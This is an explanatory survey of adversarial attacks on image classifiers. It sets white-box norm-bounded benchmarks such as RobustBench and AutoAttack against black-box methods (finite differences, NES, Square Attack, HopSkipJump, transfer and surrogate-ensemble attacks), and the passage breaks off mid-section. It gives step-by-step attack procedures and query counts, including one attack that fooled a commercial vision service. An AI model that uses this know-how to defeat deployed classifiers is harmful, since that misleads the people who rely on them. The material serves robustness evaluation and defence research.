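# Black-box, semantic and patch attacks compared with white-box norm-bounded attacks

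## What does a white-box norm-bounded benchmark measure, and what does it leave out?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, without changing the correct answer. Most research on the subject deals with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier can correctly label a photograph of a dog, then label it a truck after a change too faint for a person to notice. Benchmarks of adversarial robustness measure how often this happens. In the best-known ones, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount.

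Many attackers don't fit the standard white-box norm-bounded setting. Some can only send images to a model and read its outputs. Some shift the colours or rotate the image, which changes the pixel values a lot but the content very little. Others print a patch and stick it on a road sign. Whether a good score in the standard setting indicates robustness to these attacks depends on what the score measures.

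*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do, or targeted, meaning that the attacker wants a particular wrong label. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients (the rates at which the model's error changes as each pixel value changes), as well as how any defence works. A black-box attacker knows less. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on their own substitute model, called a surrogate, and then tries it on the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target and sees its confidence in each class, while in a decision-based attack they see only the winning label. Capabilities are the changes that the attacker may make, and most benchmarks limit a norm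 of those changes.

### Measuring the size of a change

A colour image is a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and by convention each number lies between 0 and 1. The perturbation, δ, is the altered image minus the original. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The l-0 norm is the count of changed pixels. The l-2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, caps whichever norm the threat model uses. Under an l-infinity budget of 4/255, an attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file.

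Changes rank very differently under these norms. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Such a picture has 50,176 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values in total. If an attacker moves n values by the same amount c, the l-2 size of the change is c√n. If we ignore the clipping that keeps values between 0 and 1, three simple changes have the following sizes.

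| Change | Pixels changed (l-0) | l-2 size | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 50,176 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| Brightness rises by 0.1 everywhere | 50,176 | 38.8 | 25.5/255 |
| A 50 by 50 patch turns from black to white | 2,500 | 86.6 | 255/255 |

A person looking at the brightened picture sees a slightly paler version of the same scene, yet the change is more than six times the l-infinity budget. The patch covers about 5% of the picture and leaves the rest alone, and by l-2 length it is the largest change of all. (86.6 is a ceiling. On a mid-grey background no value can move by more than half the range, and the ceiling drops to 43.3.)

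A bigger budget does not fix this. An l-2 budget of 86.6 would cover every possible patch of that size, but it would also allow the attacker to change every value in the image by about 57/255, roughly fourteen times the usual l-infinity limit.

### Robustness as a worst case

Write Δ for the allowed set, the collection of all perturbations that the threat model permits. The robust accuracy of a classifier f over Δ is the share of test images x, with correct label y, for which

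f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ.

An image counts as a failure if any perturbation in Δ makes the model misclassify it, but nobody can try every perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) points out that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and that for norm limits it is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently) even when the network has a single layer. Evaluators therefore attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly.

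That count can only overstate robustness. If an attack finds a δ in Δ that changes the label, the model is not robust on that image. If the attack finds nothing, there may be no such δ, or the search may have missed it. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the robust accuracy, and how close it comes depends on how good the attack is. The tutorial that Croce and colleagues supply with their software gives an example. It uses 50 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and one fixed model that labels 46 of them correctly. A plain gradient attack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 leaves 29 correct, a better-tuned version leaves 27, and a further run with a different loss function leaves 26. The model's apparent robustness thus drops from 58% to 52%.

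Certification methods prove, for some of the images, that no δ in Δ changes the label. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, usually a loose one. For one model on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, its makers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the standard attacks give an upper bound of 32.64%. The two bounds differ by only 40 of the 10,000 test images. These tight bounds came with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images, of which the model labels only 44.73% correctly.

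Some papers instead report attack success rates, which depend on the choice of denominator. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide the number of new errors by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, but for targeted attacks they divide by the total number of test images. If an untargeted attack lowers a model's accuracy from 93.68% to 73.71%, its success rate by their definition is 21.3%, whereas subtracting 73.71 from 100 would give 26.3%.

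### How the standard attacks work

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic white-box method. It treats the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, as something to push up:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the allowed set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. It gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
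3. Move every value by a small step, α, in that direction. Under an l-infinity limit only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to the gradient computation and repeat, then perhaps start again from another random point.

Each round computes x′ = clip(x + α · sign(∇J(x, y))), where x is the current image, J is the loss and clip is the projection. An l-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can move every value by the full step α and needs only the sign of the gradient. Under an l-2 limit, moving one value leaves less distance for the others, so the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation at once.

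The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives typical settings for this kind of update. Most experiments use a step size of 0.15ε, and those that trace how white-box accuracy falls as the budget grows use 20 steps. Twenty steps of that size can move a value by 3ε, which is more than enough to take it from one edge of its permitted range to the other.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. For each batch of training images, the trainer first runs PGD against the model as it currently stands, and then updates the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. That amounts to a min-max problem:

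minimise over θ the average, over training images, of the maximum over δ in Δ of J(x + δ, y; θ).

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with an accompanying test framework, credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation and with the CIFAR-10 benchmark at 8/255 that grew out of it. Adversarial training is slow, because even a three-step attack requires three gradient computations before the one that updates the model. But when Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models, most of them with some defence, the adversarially trained models were the most robust. The training objective includes only perturbations in the allowed set Δ, though, so it does not train the model to resist any others.

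PGD alone is an unreliable test of robustness. With a poorly chosen step size or too few iterations, it misses adversarial examples. Some defences also make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking, so attacks that follow those gradients fail. The usual remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

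AutoAttack first runs Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. It then runs Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss. Logits are the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. Multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change this loss, so inflating a model's confidence this way doesn't protect it from the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists this second attack in its targeted form, which aims at particular wrong classes. Next comes Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last is Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes and uses the model's scores instead of gradients. A "white-box" score from AutoAttack therefore combines the results of white-box and black-box attacks.

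Each of AutoAttack's four attacks runs only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, so the final figure is the share it classifies correctly under all four. How much PGD alone overstates robustness varies by model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists both figures for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. For a ResNet-101, an older kind of network, accuracy was 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. For a Swin-L transformer, the strongest of the four, accuracy was 63.9% and 62.3%, a gap of 1.6 points.

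### RobustBench and its current scores

RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack under fixed perturbation budgets. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier literature, on the assumption that changes of this size don't alter the correct label. The leaders below come from the RobustBench tables of April 2026 for the two CIFAR l-infinity tracks and May 2026 for the other norm-bounded tracks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

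| Test set | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

An ordinary model with no adversarial training scores 0% on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. Madry and colleagues' 2018 entry scores 44.04% on the main CIFAR-10 track, so the gains since then are real. The current CIFAR-10 leader trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The ImageNet leader comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which pre-trains a model to fill in masked parts of attacked images while limiting how much information about the attack its internal representation retains. It leads the next entry by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 images in a standard ImageNet run, which is too small a difference to rank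 one above the other.

Even the scores on the two CIFAR-10 tracks are not comparable, because each track allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the l-infinity limit, produces a change with an l-2 size of 1.74, more than three times the l-2 limit of 0.5. Under that l-2 limit, an attacker can change a single value by half the full range, which is about 16 times the l-infinity limit.

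AutoAttack accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. For example, MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained model. With it, one CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on the RobustBench leaderboard. An adapted attack, which replaces the awkward component with a smoother function when computing gradients, lowers its accuracy to 73.10% and moves it to second place. On CIFAR-100, a MeanSparse model similarly falls from 44.78% to 42.25% and loses first place. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy and so names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on all four tracks, but MeanSparse leads none of them when models are ranked by their accuracy under the best-known attack on each.

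Croce and colleagues try to limit such surprises by restricting which models can enter. A model must have gradients that are not mostly zero, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, and no standard test for them has proved reliable. As a result, readers can learn little from the table about randomised defences, whatever their merits.

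Bunzel also notes that the newest model in the table dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, published that year, reported 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a model of a billion parameters and a billion training images. That figure is self-reported, and the model is missing from RobustBench's downloadable collection, so 59.68% is best read as the top score on one list, not the highest anyone has reached. The leaderboard also doesn't show how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. Bunzel compares them with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture and finds an average loss of 4 to 14 points, depending on the track.

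### Changing the allowed set, or restricting knowledge

The steps of PGD show how other attacks differ from this set-up. PGD uses the attacker's knowledge of the model to compute a gradient, and it uses the allowed set to pick a starting point and to project the result back. The attacker's knowledge and the allowed set can be changed independently.

Patch and semantic attacks can also be white-box. With full knowledge of the model, an attacker can turn PGD into a patch attack by changing the projection so that it resets every pixel outside a 50 by 50 square and lets the pixels inside take any value. In a white-box semantic attack, the attacker follows the gradient with respect to a rotation angle or hue shift instead of separate pixels. Robust accuracy is a different quantity under each attack because Δ is different. If the new set contains the old one, worst-case accuracy can't be higher.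 But for most patches and semantic changes, neither set contains the other. For example, a brightness shift of 3/255 lies inside the ImageNet budget and a shift of 0.1 lies far outside it, while the pixel noise that PGD finds is not a brightness shift of any size. A score on one set therefore puts no limit on the score on the other, in either direction.

Models can rank differently on corrupted images than they do under a norm-bounded attack. Under AutoAttack, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 0%, while three models with adversarial training at 8/255 score around 50% to 60%. In an example included with the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues test these models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest setting of artificial fog. The ordinary model labels 74.4% correctly, and the adversarially trained models label 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. The fog is a fixed corruption rather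 than an attack, and it is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruption types in that test.

Reznik and colleagues tested robust ImageNet classifiers on images further from the original photographs. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two such classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Exactly one of the two models matches the person's choice on every such picture, so the average agreement has to be 50%. The headline result, that each classifier agreed with people about half the time on pictures built around its own disagreements, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another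 81.3% of the time. These models are stable in a small neighbourhood of each test photograph, but elsewhere their category boundaries still differ from people's.

Black-box attacks search the same set Δ but without access to the model's gradients. Robust accuracy over Δ is defined only by the model and the set, so it does not depend on what an attacker knows. Any perturbation that a black-box attacker finds is already in Δ, and a white-box attacker could find it by running the same method. No black-box attack can therefore push accuracy below what an optimal white-box attack would reach on the same set.

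White-box attacks are not always optimal in practice. Against k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence, the black-box Square Attack reduced accuracy to 18.50%, more than ten points lower than AutoAttack's white-box attacks had. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The white-box attacks did worse despite having full access to the model, because its gradients were a poor guide to where the adversarial examples lay.

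## How can an attacker succeed without seeing the model's gradients?

PGD needs the gradient only to choose the direction of each step. An attacker who can't compute the gradient can estimate it from the model's outputs, try random changes and keep those that help, or use the gradient of a different model and hope the resulting attack also works on the target. The choice depends on what the target returns and what data and models the attacker has.

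### What the attacker receives, and what the attacker already has

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by their assumptions about the attacker. Their taxonomy separates attackers who can query the target model before the real attack from those who can't, and divides the first group by how much information the model returns for each query.

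| What comes back | A case where this happens | Attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Malware has to get past a filter that its writer can't test | Transfer attacks |
| The winning label | A face-recognition tool answers only "match" or "no match" | HopSkipJump |
| Scores for the top few classes | Google's Cloud Vision service | A variant of NES |
| Scores for every class | A model runs on the attacker's own machine, with its parameters locked in secure hardware | Finite differences, NES, Square Attack |

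Published attacks that see more of the model's output haven't always been stronger. Commercial services commonly return only the top few scores, but only one attack in the survey was designed for that setting. Suya and colleagues built a better one by adapting Square Attack, and tested it with a limit of 100,000 queries per image and only the top class's score visible. SignFlip, an older attack that uses only the label, beat it most of the time.

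The taxonomy's other two dimensions are the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. Quality depends on how much the data overlaps with the target's training data, in images or labels, and quantity is sufficient if the attacker can train a useful model on the data. An attacker who has no images but downloads a pretrained model still benefits from the images it was trained on, so Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker by the quality of that model's training data. They found almost no work on attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case.

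### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the target returns all its scores, so that the attacker can compute the loss J for any image they send. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient by finite differences. They nudge one pixel value up by a small amount h, then down by the same amount, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two points:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

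Here eᵢ is 1 at the i-th pixel value and 0 everywhere else. The formula uses two queries to estimate one entry of the gradient, so a full estimate for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture takes 301,056 queries. A one-sided version compares each nudged image with the same unaltered one, which almost halves the number of queries but gives a less accurate estimate. For a 200 by 200 pixel picture, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives totals of 120,001 queries for the one-sided version and 240,000 for the two-sided version.

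Estimating a single two-sided gradient takes about 300,000 queries, so twenty steps of PGD would take about six million. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, and at that rate one gradient takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. It would cost over $700 at the 2018 price of the image-recognition company Clarifai, which charged $2.40 per thousand requests.

ZOO estimates the gradient for 128 randomly chosen pixel values at a time, using two queries for each, and updates only those values. On large images it first searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarges it to fit. Later it moves to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions where the perturbation has changed most. ZOO also assumes that the attacker can submit very precise pixel values. It changes each value by h = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness step in an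 ordinary image file, so a service that accepts only such files would round the change away.

#### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixel values at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws a random direction u, in which every entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It queries the target a small distance σ along u and the same distance the other way. The two answers give the slope of the loss along u, and NES multiplies u by that slope. It then averages the results over several random directions:

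ĝ = average over u of { [J(x + σu) − J(x − σu)] / 2σ } · u

If the loss is nearly linear over such small distances, its slope along u is u·g, where g is the true gradient. The average of (u·g)u over all possible directions is g, because the entries of u are independent and have variance 1. So the estimate is right on average, no matter how few directions the attacker uses.

The gradient estimate is also very noisy. Ilyas and colleagues describe using 50 queries per estimate, or 25 random directions and their opposites, though their pseudocode implies 100 queries. They attack the Inception-v3 network, whose input images have 268,203 values. With m directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(m/d), which here is about 0.01, so each estimate is almost at a right angle to the gradient. The attack still works because the random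 errors in other directions largely cancel over many steps, while the small components along the gradient add up.

Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in PGD for targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13/255, or three times the usual ImageNet budget). The attack succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one complete two-sided gradient on the same network.

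The attack needs more queries when the target returns less information. If the attacker sees only the top few scores, an ordinary starting image gives no score for the class they want. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture of that class, such as a dog, and change it step by step toward the original image while keeping "dog" among the visible classes. With only the top class and its score visible, this succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. They also used it on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of varying length with scores that aren't probabilities, and got the service to label a picture of skiers "dog" with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

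When the model returns only labels, the attacker can estimate a substitute for the score by adding random noise to 50 copies of the current image and recording how often the wanted label still appears. An image deep inside the wanted class keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge, so this frequency roughly tracks the hidden score. Each evaluation now takes 50 queries. The median number of queries per attack rose to 2.7 million, and the attack succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images.

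### Square Attack: random search

Square Attack also needs the scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, measure progress by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The image is misclassified once the margin falls below zero. Under an l-infinity budget ε, the untargeted attack runs as follows:

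1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift red, green and blue by +ε or −ε, with each sign chosen at random.
2. Take the current side length from a fixed schedule and place a square of that size at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to every value inside the square, then clip the total change back to the budget.
4. Send the new image to the target. If the margin has shrunk, keep the square, and otherwise discard it.
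5. Stop if the label is wrong. If not, draw another square.

The step of 2ε keeps every value as far from the original as the budget allows, except in pixels near pure black or white. A value at −ε jumps to +ε, and a value already at +ε stays there after clipping. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this step because successful l-infinity perturbations usually lie at these extremes.

The squares start large and shrink, much as an optimiser's steps do. In the ImageNet experiments, the first squares cover 5% of the picture, or 50 by 50 pixels at the standard size. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The squares are 25 pixels wide after 50 queries and 3 pixels wide by the end.

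Square changes work well against convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window, and among shapes of equal area, a square contains the most complete windows. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 positions of a 3 by 3 pixel filter, while a 3 by 12 strip contains 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each part of the attack's design on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05. All the versions below eventually fooled the network on every image.

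| Shape of each change | Signs inside it | Starting point | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square eliminates most of the queries, and using one sign per colour roughly halves the rest. The stripes matter most for easy images. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the median number of queries was one, so the random stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images. Much of the attack's speed therefore comes from ordinary convolutional networks being vulnerable to fine regular patterns. These counts are for untargeted attacks, so they don't show that Square Attack is a hundred times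 faster than NES on the same task.

Under an l-2 budget, the attack instead picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one and spends the freed length in the other.

### HopSkipJump: searching along the boundary

A label shows whether a small change has helped only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the answer. If a model classifies a picture as a cat with high confidence, it also labels every slightly altered copy "cat". *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which puts 59 black-box attacks into one code base, describes the resulting difference in strategy. Score-based attacks start from a correctly classified image and try to cross the boundary without exceeding the budget, whereas decision-based attacks start on the far side and try to get closer to the original.

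Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, follow the second strategy. For an untargeted attack they mix the original picture with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack they start from a real picture of the wanted class. Each round then has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** Blend the current image with the original and test the label. If it is still wrong, blend in more of the original, and if it is right, blend in less. Each query halves the remaining interval. At the standard ImageNet size, the l-2 version's stopping rule takes about 26 queries.
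2. **Estimate a direction.** Try many tiny random changes around this boundary point. Give each one +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, subtract the average of these numbers, multiply each change by its result and add them all up.
3. **Step away from the boundary.** Move in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong class. The first step length to try is the current distance from the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. Halve it until the label is wrong, then begin the next round.

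The direction estimate works because a smooth boundary is almost flat at close range, so about half the random changes land on each side of it. Their components parallel to the boundary cancel in the sum, leaving a vector perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient there. Subtracting the average reduces the noise when the boundary point is slightly off and one label dominates. The method resembles NES, except that each sample contributes only one bit.

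Stepping deeper into the wrong class gives the next search a new line back toward the original image, and that line usually meets the boundary at a closer point. The process settles where the line from the original to the boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. That point may be only a local minimum, with a closer adversarial image somewhere else.

The number of random changes grows from 100 in round one to 100√t in round t, so that later estimates are less noisy. A budget of 25,000 queries allows about 50 rounds. The earlier Boundary Attack also moves along the boundary, but it discards every trial that the model still classifies correctly, while HopSkipJump uses those trials too. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two on 100 ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50, measuring the median l-2 distance from the original.

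| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The l-infinity version reaches a median perturbation of 0.017, or 4.3/255, after 5,000 queries in an untargeted attack. An attacker who sees only an undefended model's predicted labels can therefore get close to the standard budget of 4/255 on about half the images. Targeted attacks are far harder because they start from an unrelated picture. On ImageNet, they still hadn't matched a white-box attack after 25,000 queries, but 5,000 to 10,000 queries were enough on CIFAR-10, where the pictures are much smaller.

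### Why adversarial examples transfer

An attacker who gets no output from the target can use only a transfer attack. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) traces this approach to an attack that did query the target. The attacker had part of the target's training data, asked the target to label it, trained a new model on those labels and then ran white-box attacks on the copy to find inputs that might also fool the target. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, this worked for small networks that read handwritten digits but hardly scaled to ImageNet. Attackers can now skip the training and download a public model for the same task.

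A rough calculation shows why the result can carry over. Let s be the surrogate's gradient and t the target's. The attacker changes every pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of s, and if the target's loss is nearly linear over this distance, it rises by about

ε · Σ sign(sᵢ) · tᵢ.

With full access to the target, an attacker could use the same budget to raise its loss by ε · Σ |tᵢ|, to first order, where t is the gradient of that loss. If all the entries of t have the same size and the two models' gradients agree in sign on 55% of the pixel values, the attacker without that access gets 10% of this increase. Typical random signs would give about a quarter of 1% on a picture of 150,528 values. Two models trained on similar pictures for the same task tend to rely on similar features, so their gradients agree more often than chance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also offer local linearity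 as one possible explanation, together with the networks' ability to generalise.

How well an attack transfers therefore depends on more than its success on the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 surrogate and an l-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. The figures are the percentages of all attacked images that each model misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters over it.

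| Method on the surrogate | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and neighbourhood averaging | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the attack's success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other model in the table. The small steps follow details of the surrogate's loss that the other models don't share.

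Momentum smooths those details out. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running total:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

They then step along the sign of g_new. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, stops a single large gradient from dominating. Directions that recur from step to step build up, and those that flip back and forth cancel. Neighbourhood averaging, which Wang and colleagues list as variance tuning, in effect replaces the gradient at the current image with an average over random nearby points.

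Input variation applies the same idea to the image. Before computing each gradient, the attacker transforms the image, for example by resizing or shifting it, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions. Suya and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, in which developers alter training images to help a model generalise to new data, except that here the perturbation has to generalise to new models.

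An ensemble of surrogates extends this from altered pictures to different models. With K surrogates, the attacker looks for a δ within the budget that maximises

w₁J₁(x + δ) + … + w_K J_K(x + δ),

where Jₖ is the loss of the k-th surrogate and the weights w are often equal. A change that exploits a quirk of one network gains little from the others, so the search favours changes that fool several. The attacker can also continue after the surrogates have changed their answer, until the wrong class leads by a comfortable margin. This leaves some room for differences between the surrogates and the target.

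Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones because the surrogate and the target must make the same error, and many of the changes that make one model err won't do that. Ilyas and colleagues describe an attack on Clarifai's commercial classifier that used an ensemble of ImageNet models to produce targeted examples without querying the classifier. Of these examples, 18% transferred.

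### Steering surrogates with queries

Transfer attacks don't query the target but often fail, while query attacks succeed more reliably but may need thousands of queries. Hybrid attacks combine the two. In some, a surrogate supplies a good starting image for a query attack or narrows the directions it searches. In others, the attacker uses the target's outputs to retrain the surrogates or adjust each one's weight in an ensemble.

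BASES (blackbox attacks via surrogate ensemble search) changes the weights in the sum above. It first computes a perturbation entirely on the surrogates, sends the result to the target and reads the scores. Then it raises or lowers one weight, computes a new perturbation and keeps the new weight if the target's loss has moved the right way. The computationally heavy optimisation over pixels runs on the attacker's own machine. The queries only guide the search over weights, which with ten surrogates involves ten numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values.

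TREMBA (transferable embedding-based black-box attack) instead searches a smaller space. The attacker first trains a generator on a surrogate model. The generator's encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns that list into a perturbation that fools the surrogate. To attack the target, the attacker keeps the decoder fixed and uses NES to adjust the list according to the target's scores. Even a random change to the list produces the kind of pattern that fools the surrogate, and each NES estimate is less noisy because there are fewer dimensions to search.

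This restriction can also make an attack fail. BASES can only find perturbations that some weighting of its surrogates produces, and TREMBA only those its decoder can generate. If none of these fool the target, more queries won't help. Where suitable surrogates exist, they do save queries. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks with surrogates, including BASES, needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations than those without. Comparisons between attacks have to give each the same resources. When Suya and colleagues added surrogate models to an older query attack that a newer method had reportedly beaten, the older attack outperformed the newer one.

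## What do black-box attacks reveal that a white-box score does not?

A black-box attack can't beat an optimal white-box attack on the same set of perturbations, but it sometimes finds errors that real white-box attacks miss. Black-box tests also measure things that even an exact robust accuracy score leaves out, such as how many queries a successful attack takes and what an attacker can achieve against a system whose parameters are secret.

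### Catching a failed white-box test

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a value rarely changes its rounded level, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD would never leave its starting point, and the model would look robust. But the levels are only 17/255 apart, so a shift of 4/255 moves roughly a quarter of the values to the next level, which can change the network's scores. Square Attack compares the scores before and after such shifts, so it can still make progress. A transfer attack can also work, because the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate that does no rounding.

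That is the simplest form of gradient masking. Other defences produce misleading gradients rather than zero gradients. Square Attack did better than AutoAttack's white-box attacks on one of these, the 2020 defence k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can change which activations are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point doesn't predict the loss a short distance away.

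If a black-box attack finds an adversarial example on an image where a white-box attack with the same budget found none, the white-box test failed on that image. Gradient masking may be the cause, but a badly tuned PGD attack also misses adversarial examples, so an evaluator should retune PGD before concluding that the defence masks gradients.

This comparison works only if both attacks have the same budget. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes an early study in which Papernot and colleagues trained models on perturbations of different sizes. Training on small perturbations led to gradient masking, which their black-box attack got past by doubling its perturbation budget. Training on larger perturbations made the models more robust. This is weaker evidence than the k-Winners-Take-All result, because doubling the budget gives any attack more adversarial examples to find.

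If the black-box attack breaks no images that the white-box attack missed, the gradients may be sound, or both attacks may have failed. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly as this kind of check, but its combined score doesn't show the result. Evaluators also need the number of images that Square Attack breaks after the three gradient-based attacks fail, because a large number makes the gradients suspect.

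The same reasoning applies to black-box attacks that receive different amounts of output. An attacker who receives the top class and its score can ignore the score, so the best attack using both can't be worse than the best attack using the label alone. Yet the top-score version of Square Attack that Suya and colleagues built mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. This version of Square Attack had clearly beaten the version of NES designed for the same setting, so both top-score attacks make poor use of the score.

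Seeing every score helps an attacker. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images, while attacks that saw every score succeeded on nearly all. A service that returns only one score is therefore harder to attack for now, but a better attack for that setting could remove much of this protection.

### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained models

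Papers on transfer attacks often report high success rates against undefended networks, using perturbation budgets several times larger than RobustBench allows. Djilani and colleagues instead used RobustBench's own ImageNet setting, with the same 5,000 images and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. They ran untargeted attacks of three kinds: transfer attacks, query attacks, and hybrids that combine a surrogate model with queries.

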